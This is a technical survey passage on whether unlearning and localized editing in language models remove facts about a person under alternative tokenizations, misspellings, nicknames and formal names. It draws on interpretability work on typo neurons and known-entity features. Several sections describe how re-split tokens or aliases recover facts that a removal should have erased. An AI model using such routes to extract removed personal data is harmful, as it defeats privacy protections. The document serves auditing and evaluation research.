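A wrong letter is harder for the model to handle than an unusual split, because some of the pieces no longer belong to the word. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their vocabulary test after swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. At the best layer, the closest vector belonged to the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases, half the rate for words that were only split. When success at any layer counted, the model recovered 66% of the misspelled words and 93.2% of the split ones.

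In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still complete a task when the text contains typing errors. They gave models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". They kept only definitions that a model answered correctly when there were no typing errors, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token, so that "young" might become "youneg". With one such typing error, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 models was 0.86 with 2 billion parameters, 0.93 with 9 billion and 0.95 with 27 billion.

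To find out which neurons handle the errors, they compared each neuron's average activation on three versions of the same text:

*typo score = activation with the error − the larger of (activation on the clean text, activation on the clean text split into as many tokens)*

The last version helps rule out neurons that respond only to the extra tokens an error creates, not to the misspelling itself. Tsuji and colleagues labelled the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons" and switched them off. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

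| Model | One error, nothing off | One error, random neurons off | One error, typo neurons off | No error, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they don't seem to handle only typos. Switching them off lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 0.16 on clean text, where it started at 1.00, and by 0.13 on text with an error. The researchers think these neurons also process general features of grammar and word formation.

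All the models had many typo neurons in the middle layers, which draw on the wider sentence. The Gemma 2 models also had many in the early layers, while the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in the late ones. Gemma 2 had more active typo neurons between about 20% and 40% of the way through its layers when it answered correctly despite a typo than when it failed. Typo repair therefore isn't confined to the early layers where models assemble intact words.

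The researchers point out a serious gap in this evidence. Their method finds neurons that respond to errors but can't distinguish those that repair the damage from those that are only affected by it. They also ran each experiment only once.

Context may help less with names than with the words in these definitions. In "a youneg swan", the rest of the phrase is almost enough to identify the misspelled word. In "Where was Yekatarina Zhuravlyova born?", only the surname points to the right woman. The accuracy of 0.86 to 0.95 is probably too high an estimate for rare names. The 40% from the single-word test may be closer, although that test also used common words that have their own token.

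### From first name and surname to one person

After the model joins the pieces of "Zhuravlyova" into a surname, it still has to connect the surname with "Yekaterina". Busigin and Pinter's results make it uncertain whether the same process does both. When they repeated the attention test on two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. It is unclear which result applies better to a full name, which has two words but refers to one person.

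Kamoda and colleagues found signs that GPT-2 links first names to surnames in its first attention layer. Using only that layer's weights, without running the model on any text, they computed how strongly each token in the 50,257-token vocabulary attends to every other token. In one attention head, the highest-scoring tokens for "Jackson" were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The same head's highest-scoring token for "iens" was "sap", the first half of "sapiens", so it links the parts of a name much as it links the parts of a word.

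The fourth token for "Jackson" was "Michael" again, but without the preceding space. GPT-2 has separate tokens for the two forms and has learned the link to "Jackson" for both. It would also need to have learned a link for a nickname or a misspelling. A high score shows only that a surname draws on a first name, not that the two become one representation. GPT-2 is also small and old, and the links for a private individual's name would be much weaker than those for Michael Jackson.

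In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced the later steps in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They copied hidden states from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones to see where this restored the correct answer. Early attention heads merged the name into its last token. Later heads moved facts from there to the end of the question, where the answer begins. In the smaller model, two heads in layers 18 and 20 of 26 matter for basketball players, movies, cities and songs.

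In English word order, the entity representation forms at the end of the surname. "Katya Zhuravlyova" and "Yekaterina Zhuravlyova" have the same surname pieces, so attention has to carry the difference between the first names to that position. For "Ekaterina Zhuravleva", the last pieces probably differ as well, so the final vector starts from a different embedding.

### When the model recognizes a name

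Once a model has assembled a name, its hidden state seems to encode whether the name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state down into a large set of directions, with only a few active at a time. Researchers call a direction a feature when it corresponds to something they can recognize.

They sorted players, movies, cities and songs by whether Gemma 2 could answer questions about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they scored each feature at the last token of the name:

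*separation = share of known entities on which the feature is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active*

Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The features that best separated the two appeared in the middle layers, at around layer 9 in the smaller model. In the researchers' examples, Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men* activate the feature for known entities, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent "20 Angry Men" activate the feature for unknown ones.

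The features also influence what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smaller model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-entity feature also reduced later heads' attention to the name, and those heads retrieve the facts by attending to it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

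Strengthening a feature leaves the weights unchanged, so the facts about the basketball player were still in the model while it declined to give them. A misspelling that activates the unknown-entity feature could have the same effect. The model would reply that it has no information on "Yekatarina Zhuravlyova", and an audit could mistake this for successful forgetting even though the facts remained available under another spelling. The audit would need baseline recall for that misspelling to detect the mistake.

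Unlearning could also cause this state, deliberately or by accident. Training a model to refuse questions under the canonical name might teach it mainly to treat that name as unfamiliar. A variant that still activates the known-entity feature could then lead the model to recall the facts. Ferrando and colleagues did not study unlearning, so this possibility still needs testing.

A misspelled word can still activate the feature for the correct spelling. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including when someone misspells it. But "green" is far more common than any surname, and the model has probably seen most of its misspellings.

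Recognizing a name is also different from having the facts right. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examines the activations of four Polish language models for athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and distinguishes familiarity with an entity from the reliability of the model's answers about it. A known-entity feature that is active after unlearning would be a reason to ask the model more questions, but it wouldn't prove that any particular fact had survived.

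### Where two forms of a name meet

These findings suggest how unlearning would affect name variants when it changes the model at one chosen layer, as RMU and localized edits do. If the canonical name and a variant produce nearly the same vector before that layer, the changed layer should treat them alike, and the model would forget both, even if the variant never appeared in the forget set.

If the representations of the variant and the canonical name converge only after the layer that unlearning changed, the variant passes through that layer as a vector the removal didn't target. It can then follow the canonical name's usual path through later layers, where the facts may still be available. If the representations never converge, the model processes the variant through a separate path, and a removal trained on the canonical name may not affect it at all.

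Gemma 2 2B assembles words split into four pieces by about layer 5, distinguishes known from unknown entities best at around layer 9, and extracts facts at layers 18 and 20. Unlearning that changes layer 3 would therefore act before the model has assembled many longer names. At layer 12, it would act after the model has assembled most intact names, but perhaps before it has repaired some of the misspelled ones.

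This prediction simplifies how the models work. Gradient ascent and NPO can adjust weights in every layer, so there is no single point before or after which two forms of a name can converge. Kaplan and colleagues found that attention to the earlier pieces of a name fell by up to 90% but did not disappear, so later layers can still draw on those pieces directly. The vectors for two forms may also be similar but not identical, in which case the effect of an edit depends on how much they overlap.

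The layer at which a word's pieces come together also depends on the measurement. For split words in Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter find that the last piece carries most of what the model needs by layer 2, whereas Kaplan and colleagues find that its hidden state most resembles the whole word's vocabulary entry at around layer 15. The first result concerns when the necessary information arrives and the second when it takes a particular form, and unlearning may depend on either.

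A developer with access to the model's hidden states can measure convergence before unlearning. They ask the same question under the canonical name and under each variant, record the hidden state at the last token of the name in every layer, and compute the cosine similarity between the canonical name's state and each variant's. Inserting any two names into the same question produces somewhat similar vectors, so the developer also measures the similarity between the canonical name and several unrelated names. A variant's similarity has to exceed that baseline to indicate convergence.

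The evidence suggests a rough order in which the forms of Zhuravlyova's name converge. An alternative tokenization of the canonical name should converge soonest, since every letter is right. "Yekatarina" may converge in the middle layers or not at all. Convergence for "Katya" depends on whether the model has learned that this first name and surname belong to the same woman. The Cyrillic form shares no letters with the canonical name. The forms that converge late or never are the ones to test first after the removal, as long as their baseline recall was well above chance.

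## How removal methods behave when the same letters are split into different tokens

An alternative tokenization of the canonical name keeps every letter, so if a removal fails under it, the split must be the cause. Jain, Day and Can (2026) study such splits in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* for the same reason, since a typing error or a paraphrase changes the text as well as the tokens.

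One study followed OLMo-2-7B through training and gave it coding problems, each split into tokens in many different ways. At each layer, the study compared the hidden state at the prompt's last token with the one from the canonical tokenization. The gap shrank considerably during training in every layer except the last, but it never closed. The model had learned to treat different splits of a text as nearly the same, and a localized edit can depend on the small differences that remain.

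Models that have not undergone any removal also recall many facts from re-split questions, so an audit has something to measure. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) compares accuracy on WikidataQA, a set of short-answer questions:

| Model | Canonical tokenization | Random split | Split into characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 66.2% | 60.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.2% | 44.4% | 41.0% |

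On questions from the TOFU benchmark, random splits cost Qwen and Llama nothing, while OLMo lost 12.8 points.

### How a localized edit finds its target

Most localized edits build on ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find out where GPT-2 XL looks up facts, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name in a question, then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward blocks.

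A feed-forward block contains two weight matrices. The first turns the hidden state into a vector that Meng and colleagues call the key. At the last token of a name, the key encodes the subject. The second, *W*, multiplies the key to produce the block's output, called the value, which carries facts about the subject.

ROME changes only *W*. The developer computes the key *k∗* from the canonical name, then finds a new value *v* that makes the model give a different answer, such as "unknown" for a removal. The edit adjusts *W* so that *k∗* produces *v*.

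### What share of the edit reaches another split

Many changes to *W* would achieve this. The smallest one is:

*ΔW = (v − Wk∗)k∗ᵀ ÷ (k∗ᵀk∗)*

Now suppose that another split of the same name produces a slightly different key, *k′*. Multiplying the change by this key gives the effect of the edit on that split:

*ΔWk′ = (v − Wk∗) × (k∗ · k′) ÷ (k∗ · k∗)*

The first factor, *v − Wk∗*, is the full change that the canonical name receives. The rest is a single number, the share of that change that reaches the other split:

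*share = (k∗ · k′) ÷ (k∗ · k∗)*

The share is 1 for the canonical name and 0 for a key at right angles to *k∗*. It also depends on the key's length, so a key that points in the same direction as *k∗* but is half as long receives half the change.

A model picks its answer by giving each candidate a score. Suppose that before the edit, Zhuravlyova's real birthplace leads the next candidate by 4 points, and that the full edit moves this lead by −10. The lead under any other split is then:

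*lead after the edit = 4 − 10 × share*

Under the canonical name, the lead is −6 and the model no longer gives the birthplace. At a share of 0.9, the lead is −5 and the model doesn't give the birthplace under that split either. At a share of 0.3, the lead is +1, so the model still gives it. The lead is zero at a share of 0.4.

A split with a share of 0.3 falls below this threshold, so the model gives the old answer just as it would without the edit. The threshold is higher for facts with a larger lead. A fact with a lead of 8 has a threshold of 0.8, so the facts the model knows best should survive under the most splits. Doubling the strength of the edit would lower the break-even share for the birthplace from 0.4 to 0.2, but it would also double the effect on anyone else whose key overlaps with *k∗*.

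The example assumes that every split has the same lead before the edit, although a split with weaker baseline recall probably starts with a smaller one. It also assumes that later layers pass the change on in proportion, which is only roughly true.

### Why real editors whiten the keys

The keys of different names have a lot in common, so under the formula above an edit to one person would reach almost everybody. ROME compensates for this with the matrix *C*, which describes how keys typically vary and which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, a form of whitening, reduces the influence of directions in which all keys are large:

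*whitened share = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k′) ÷ (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)*

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the same quantity in *Knowledge in Superposition* to explain why a model deteriorates after many edits. They calculated it for pairs of different facts in six model families. Most values were close to zero, with a few large exceptions, and they were closer to zero in larger models. An edit should therefore leave most unrelated facts alone. But Hu and colleagues did not compare two forms of one name. Whitening can also reduce the share that a variant receives.

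In a made-up example, each key has only two numbers. The first is large for every name, with a typical square of 100. The second distinguishes one person from another and has a typical square of 1.

| Key | Plain share | Whitened share |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical name (10, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Same name, different split (10, 0.25) | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Another person (10, −0.5) | 0.95 | 0 |

Whitening completely prevents the edit from affecting the other person, who would otherwise be affected almost as much as Zhuravlyova. But with whitening, the alternative split falls below the break-even share of 0.4, and the model still recalls the birthplace.

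The first two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so a developer who looked only at that measure would expect the edit to cover both. Before a localized edit, computing each variant's whitened share at the layer to be edited is more informative.

ROME averages the key over 50 short random passages placed before the name, so that the result doesn't depend on the preceding words. But the name has its canonical tokenization in every passage, so the average doesn't include keys from other ways of splitting it.

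### Editing several layers and several facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed MEMIT from ROME in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT can change thousands of facts at once, and it spreads each change over a range of layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), MEMIT works from the lowest layer to the highest and computes a new averaged key at each one.

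A split's total share is then roughly the average of its shares in those layers. The early layers may lower the average because the model is still assembling the name there. If a split has shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in six successive layers, the average is 0.35, just under the break-even share in the example. An edit made entirely in the sixth layer would have reached 0.6.

Even a later layer can come before the model has finished combining a word's tokens. The hidden state that mattered most in GPT-2 XL was in layer 15, but Busigin and Pinter found that this model does not finish assembling a four-token word until about layer 17. If a tokenizer splits "Zhuravlyova" into many short pieces, its key could be only partly formed at layer 15, where the edit is made.

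MEMIT also fits the new values less strictly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the difference: ROME requires the new key to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the squared error over the new facts and the preserved ones together. For a single fact in a single layer, MEMIT's formula works out as:

*share under MEMIT = whitened share × q ÷ (1 + q)*

*q* measures the weight of the new key relative to the preserved ones. If *q* is 9, the canonical name receives 90% of the change and a split with a whitened share of 0.5 receives 45%. Giving more weight to preserved facts lowers *q* and weakens the edit under every form of the name.

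The key encodes the subject rather than the particular fact, so all the facts about one person have almost the same key. A split that escapes one edit is therefore likely to escape others for the same person. Edits for the same person can also interfere with each other. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that when MEMIT changed two facts about one subject in GPT-J, the cosine similarity of their keys approached 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the second concerned a different subject. After the last edit, the developer should test all the facts again, including those that passed earlier.

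### How often the old answer survives

Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, measured how well six techniques cover alternative tokenizations. They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Tulu 3 and Tulu 3.1 have 8 billion parameters each, and OLMo 2 has 13 billion. The facts came from six datasets, including TOFU's questions about real authors.

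The test used only facts that a model answered correctly under the canonical tokenization. After a removal technique was applied, each question was split into tokens in 30 random alternative ways. The model answered each version by always choosing the most likely next token, and the measure was the number of answers that still contained the old fact.

On average, 38.6% did. The paper's text gives a range of 19% to 57% for individual combinations of model, technique and dataset, but its table of results runs from 19.7% to 58.9%. Averaging that table over the five models gives:

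| Technique | Approach | All six datasets | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Keeps changes out of directions that preserved facts use | 34.0% | 40.3% |
| CoME | Removes the old fact while inserting a new one | 35.4% | 39.8% |
| PRUNE | Limits how much repeated edits disturb the weights | 38.6% | 41.7% |
| MEMIT | Spreads each change over several layers | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| RECT | Limits the relative size of weight changes | 41.5% | 44.2% |
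| Locate-then-Unlearn | Finds neurons tied to a task and unlearns them | 42.8% | 51.7% |

No technique came close to zero. AlphaEdit did best overall, which is slightly surprising because its changes must stay within a limited set of directions. But the top five techniques are within a few points of each other, and their order varies by dataset. All six did worse than their own average on the questions about authors, the only dataset devoted to people.

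Baser and colleagues also report results from before the MEMIT edit in Llama 3. On the questions about authors, the model answered correctly for 70.1% of the alternative tokenizations before the edit and 43.8% afterwards, a relative reduction of 0.38. After the edit, it gave the newly inserted answer for 29.7% and neither answer for 26.5%.

One AlphaEdit experiment edited Llama 3 to say that George R. R. Martin wrote *1984*, and the model gave that answer under the canonical tokenization. Under one alternative tokenization it still named George Orwell, and under another it named Michael Moorcock. An audit would count the Moorcock answer as forgetting, although an unedited model could make the same mistake if the tokenization disrupted the question.

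### Limits of the measurement

The 38.6% figure is a better guide to editing than to unlearning, because four of the six techniques replace one fact with another and CoME combines replacement with removal. Only Locate-then-Unlearn is purely an unlearning method, and its developers designed it to stop tasks from interfering with each other, not to erase a person. Baser and colleagues didn't test gradient ascent, NPO or RMU.

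They also re-split the whole question, not only the name, so some of the surviving answers may depend on unusual splits of words such as "born" or "written". Re-splitting only the name could give a higher or lower figure, because re-splitting the other words affects both the edit and the model's ability to answer.

The 38.6% average may include edits that never worked. Baser and colleagues mention no filter for it, though in a later experiment they kept only edits that had made the new answer more likely than the old one under the canonical tokenization. They also don't give an average baseline, so the 38.6% can't be converted into a reduction.

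The results don't confirm the explanation based on shares either. Baser and colleagues didn't compute the overlap between keys, but they recorded how similar each split's hidden state was to the canonical one. For MEMIT on the author questions, whether a split gave the old or the new answer did not depend on similarity in the way a simple share rule would predict. The algebra shows why coverage can be incomplete, but that mechanism may not be the main reason in these models.

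### What to expect from other methods

Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO also change the matrix *W*, and the same algebra applies to them in part. In basic gradient training, the change that one token of an example causes is proportional to its key:

*ΔW = −(step size) × (error signal) × kᵀ*

Another split of the name again receives a share (*k · k′*) ÷ (*k · k*) of this change, this time without whitening. But training also changes the other layers and the attention parts, at every token of the example. In "Where was Yekaterina Zhuravlyova born?", "born" comes after the name, so a change at that token can take effect however the name is split. It can also affect questions about where other people were born.

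These methods should therefore cover alternative tokenizations better than a localized edit does, but with a greater risk of over-forgetting. Coverage also depends on how far the developer trains. If training stops when the lead in the earlier example has fallen from 4 to −2 under the canonical name, a shift of only −6, the break-even share rises from 0.4 to 0.67. NPO's updates shrink as an answer becomes unlikely, so it may stop while other splits still give the answer. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody appears to have measured it for alternative tokenizations.

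After refusal training, a model should still refuse when a name is split into different tokens if the refusal depends on the entity representation and the new split produces nearly the same one. A different split could avoid a refusal that depends on particular tokens. Peleg and colleagues suspected a token-level filter of this kind in one of their unlearned models after testing it with a lowercase "challenger".

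RMU is the hardest to predict. The hidden state for a different split may move only part of the way towards the random vector, so later layers would receive a mixture of the original state and the random vector. Experiments would be needed to show whether those layers could still extract the facts.

Baser and colleagues came closest to testing these predictions when they compared MEMIT with ordinary fine-tuning, which trained all of Llama 3's weights to give a replacement answer. They used 1,000 facts, each paired with a neighbouring fact that had a very similar hidden state. After MEMIT, 32% of the alternative tokenizations still produced the old answer, compared with 8% after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning had 5.2 times the side effects, measured by how much the probability of the correct answer to the neighbouring fact shifted.

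This supports the expectation that broader weight changes cover more splits. The damage to other knowledge is harder to judge, because Baser and colleagues trained on a single question and answer at a time, for at most 25 steps and without a retain set. They also chose neighbouring facts that an update was especially likely to damage. A developer with a good retain set might do much less harm, but might also lose some of the extra coverage.

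### Covering the missed splits

A developer could also keep the localized edit and repeat it for the splits it missed. Baser and colleagues tried this with MEMIT on the same 1,000 pairs. After each round, they looked for one alternative tokenization that still gave the old answer and used it to edit the model again.

| Method | Alternative tokenizations still giving the old answer | Side effects relative to one MEMIT edit |
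|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one round | 32% | 1.0 |
| MEMIT, two rounds | 14% | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, three rounds | 9% | 6.7 |
| MEMIT, four rounds | 4% | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2 |

At most three extra tokenizations reduced the share from 32% to 4%. This is encouraging because a question can be split in so many ways. It suggests that the keys of different splits have a lot in common, so a few examples can represent most of the others.

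The side effects grew faster than the number of rounds, with four rounds doing 8.6 times the damage of one. Hu and colleagues derive the disturbance to an unrelated fact as a sum with one term for every edit, each equal to the change that the edit makes multiplied by the share that reaches the fact. This explains why the damage grows with more edits, but not why four rounds did more than about four times the damage of one. Possibly the keys of unusual splits are less specific to their subject, so more of each later edit reaches other facts.

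Baser and colleagues describe a trade-off between covering more tokenizations (robustness) and leaving other knowledge alone (locality). They conclude that fine-tuning is less suitable than localized editing for targeted removal because of its side effects. In their results, however, fine-tuning left fewer old answers than three rounds of MEMIT and also did less damage, so localized editing seems to lose its advantage once the developer tries to cover other splits. They report all side effects as multiples of those from one MEMIT edit, without showing how serious that edit's side effects were.

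Whether the extra coverage is worth the damage depends on how people will access the model. Users of an ordinary chat service can't choose the tokens, so its developer has little reason to accept several times the side effects to cover these splits. A developer who publishes the weights can't rely on the tokenizer to prevent them, because anyone who downloads the model can supply the tokens directly.

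## Misspellings, nicknames and aliases after removal

Anyone can type a nickname or misspell a name, whereas choosing an alternative tokenization takes software. Nicknames and misspellings change the letters as well as the tokens, so a removal that covers every tokenization of the canonical name could still miss them. Testing this requires removing a person under one name and then asking the model about that person under another. The closest experiments use nicknames, shortened names and full formal names, and most of their results have more than one explanation.

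### What an answer under a variant can mean

Suppose a developer has removed Yekaterina Zhuravlyova from a model, and an auditor asks the model where Katya Zhuravlyova was born. If it gives the right birthplace, the removal doesn't hold for that form of the name, unless the model guessed. A wrong answer or a refusal could mean that the model has lost the fact, as the developer intended. There are two other explanations, and in both the fact may still be in the weights.

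| Outcome | Typical reply | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the fact | The right birthplace | It answers far more questions correctly than it does for made-up names |
| The model doesn't recognize the variant | "I don't know of anyone by that name", or a guess | The original model also did no better than chance under that form |
| The model recognizes the person but withholds the fact | A refusal, or a vague or wrong answer | The fact comes out under another form, or the model's internal state still favours it |

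Baseline recall isn't always enough to distinguish these outcomes. Suppose after removal the model correctly answers 2 of 20 questions under the misspelling "Yekatarina", down from 15 in the earlier example and no better than chance. The removal may have erased the facts, taught the model to withhold them, or made the misspelling unfamiliar. If the model still has the facts, it might reveal them under another spelling.

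### Nicknames, stage names and shortened names

RWKU, a 2024 benchmark for removing knowledge of well-known people from language models, was an early attempt to test more than one wording. It includes both ordinary and adversarial questions. One adversarial type replaces key terms with synonyms, which can put an alias in place of the person's name. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* borrows this idea and adds a separate group of questions for aliases.

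The study introduces ERUF, a removal method that records a model's activations on prompts about one person and on prompts about other subjects. The difference between the two averages is that person's signature. A small add-on shrinks the part of the hidden state that points along the signature. The developer then trains a few extra weights to reproduce the resulting answers without the add-on. This training also lowers the probability of tokens from the person's name.

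The researchers used ERUF to make Llama 3.1 8B forget eleven musical acts, including Taylor Swift, Eminem and Queen. In the alias-only questions, they replaced the canonical name with a nickname, a stage name or a shortened name such as "T. Swift". They compared ERUF with four other methods. OPT-OUT is designed to protect knowledge about neighbouring subjects, SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and ReGLU and LUNAR work on internal representations, as RMU does.

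A reply counted as "recovery" if it contained a name for the act, if it contained at least 15% of a list of associated keywords, or if the model gave at least 2% probability to associated tokens over its first eight steps. The researchers also reported how often replies contained a name for the act.

| Method | Recovery, canonical name | Recovery, alias | Reply names the act, canonical name | Reply names the act, alias |
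|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.1% | 88.9% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| OPT-OUT | 72.7% | 73.9% | 54.5% | 37.6% |
| SimNPO | 84.8% | 87.9% | 65.2% | 55.8% |
| ReGLU | 54.5% | 93.9% | 16.7% | 37.0% |
| LUNAR | 78.8% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 38.2% |
| ERUF | 12.9% | 22.5% | 1.4% | 7.9% |

OPT-OUT, SimNPO and LUNAR hardly changed recovery under the canonical name, so their high alias figures are not evidence that aliases get around a removal.

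With ReGLU, recovery fell by almost a third under the canonical name and rose slightly under aliases, a pattern that would worry an auditor. But ReGLU also damaged the model, raising its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) by 51%. The apparent rise under aliases may also come from a different set of questions, because the published percentages can't all have the same denominator. The original model's 88.9% fits 80 out of 90, while ReGLU's 93.9% fits 155 out of 165.

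ERUF is the only method in the comparison that clearly worked under the canonical name and left the model in good condition. Its recovery rates give a reduction of 0.83 under the canonical name and 0.75 under an alias. The removal carried over to most alias questions, but recovery was still nearly twice as common under an alias as under the canonical name.

Those figures probably overstate how well ERUF removes facts, because the training directly discourages the model from writing the person's name and the recovery measure gives considerable weight to whether the name appears. The measure can also understate removal. For example, it could count "I have no information about T. Swift" as recovery because the answer contains a name for her.

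Results from a second set of questions in the same study suggest that suppression may be strongest for the canonical name. ERUF reduced the share of replies that named the person from 82% to 0% for direct requests, but only from 79% to 16% for requests that used an alias. OPT-OUT did not change the share for either type of request.

The researchers also tested ERUF on RWKU, using the four musicians who appear in both RWKU and their own dataset. They measured the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply in the right order. The average fell 51% on ordinary questions, from 0.74 to 0.36, and 48% on adversarial ones, from 0.54 to 0.28. It fell less on fill-in-the-blank questions, from 0.79 to 0.60.

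About half of the measured knowledge therefore remained after a removal that had almost stopped the model from naming the same musicians. The adversarial score combines different types of question, so it doesn't show how ERUF did on the synonym questions. The alias-only results also don't separate nicknames from shortened names, which matters because "T. Swift" keeps the surname, while a nickname or stage name may share nothing with the canonical name.

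### Formal names in place of familiar ones

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tests models by replacing a familiar name with a formal one, a change called subject replacement. For example, a developer might train a model to forget the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" and then ask it for the son of Charles Philip Arthur George.

The questions come from ZsRE, a dataset that researchers often use to test model editing. Wang and colleagues trained Phi-1.3B, a small model, on the facts, then applied thirteen removal methods to a forget set of 73 of them. They scored the answers to the subject-replaced questions by F1, which is 100 when the reply has exactly the same words as the correct answer.

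The F1 score was between 85 and 97 after twelve of the thirteen methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and training the model to reply that it doesn't know the answer. A model that had never been trained on the facts scored 50. The results for reversed questions, a different test set, list the same figures for that reference model, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

Wang and colleagues give no F1 scores for the same facts under the original name, or for the subject-replaced questions before the removal. Without those scores, the auditor can't compute a reduction or tell whether the methods failed only under the new name. This weakens what appears to be the strongest evidence that forgetting one name leaves another untouched.

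There is reason to suspect the methods also failed under the original name. Wang and colleagues tuned each method to do a similar, fairly small amount of damage to other knowledge. In their test on the Harry Potter books, twelve of the methods left Llama 2 7B with F1 scores of 85 to 93 on the questions they had trained it to forget. If removal was as weak on ZsRE, the high scores under formal names would reflect weak removal in general.

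The exception among the thirteen methods leaves the weights unchanged and instead adds a prompt instruction telling the model to behave as if it had never known about the subject. Its F1 score on subject-replaced questions was 64, much closer to the reference model's 50. If the instruction used the original name, the model must have connected it with the formal name by itself and then not given the answer. Alternatively, the instruction may have made the model worse at answering in general, since its score for knowledge it should have kept was also the lowest of the thirteen, at 57.

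### Signs that a model is withholding a fact

A developer who can see inside the model can test the removal without relying on the model's replies. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* measures how much probability the model gives to words associated with a person in the first ten steps of its answer, then divides this by the same measurement from before the removal. A ratio below 1 suggests that the association has weakened, and a ratio above 1 suggests that it has strengthened.

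After ERUF, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model named the forgotten person in only 3% of its replies, but its ratio was 11. The 14-billion-parameter version named the person in 0.5% of replies and had a ratio of 0.035. Both models would have passed an audit based on names alone. The researchers treat the ratio as indirect evidence because a model can favour a word such as "singer" for reasons unrelated to the person.

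Wang and colleagues found a similar trace when they ranked the possible next tokens at each layer of a model after gradient ascent. The first token of the correct answer climbed the ranking quickly in the middle layers and still ranked high at the end.

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) used 300 questions and answers to train Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, to forget Elon Musk. Their chart shows that the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers fell sharply after one pass through this forget set. The model still named Musk in its reasoning for nearly every test question.

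The collapse is less clear in the versions of the model used in the main comparison. The overlap fell from 0.31 to 0.11 with NPO, but only to 0.27 with gradient ascent and 0.28 with GradDiff. The reasoning named Musk in 90% to 94% of cases under all three methods.

Each test question described him by one fact, such as his connection with the Hyperloop, and asked the model to choose another fact about him, such as Neuralink, from a list. The model therefore still had the association and the name after failing direct questions. None of the test questions contained a variant of his name, so the test does not show whether an alias would also have retrieved them.

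Whether a name appears in the reasoning is also an unreliable sign for private individuals. When Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO removal for lesser-known people, those people's names never appeared in the reasoning, but the model still chose the right fact 60% to 90% of the time. An auditor therefore can't take a missing name as evidence of forgetting, although a name that does appear is evidence that the model recognizes the person.

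### Frequent and rare forms of a name

A person may have one name that appears on thousands of web pages and another that appears on two. A developer would benefit from knowing whether the common one is harder to make a model forget. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) studied whether frequent facts are harder to forget than rare ones, which is the closest question that anyone can test cleanly.

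The researchers invented 10,000 people, wrote biographies for them, and trained four small models of 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on these biographies. The biographies of about a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others. The researchers also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, so that the models could answer questions about the other half from their biographies alone.

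The researchers then trained the models to forget answers about one attribute, such as the employer, for either the frequent or the rare group. With gradient ascent on the smallest model, scores on those questions dropped below 20% for both groups. In a second test, the model had to fill in the employer after the beginning of a biography. Scores on this test stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent group than for the rare group.

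The frequent facts had seemed equally forgotten only because the auditor's questions resembled the training examples. The gap between the two tests was wider for larger models. Training the model to reply "I don't know" had the most extreme effect, with biography completion never falling below 98% for either group. The model had learned not to answer the question, but it could still write the same fact in a biography.

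Krishnan and colleagues compared frequent and rare real facts, such as the capitals of countries, in OLMo-7B, a larger model with public training data. They counted how often each subject appeared near its answer in that data, and chose the two groups so that the typical frequent fact appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one. With SimNPO, the model forgot rare capitals faster and more completely than frequent ones.

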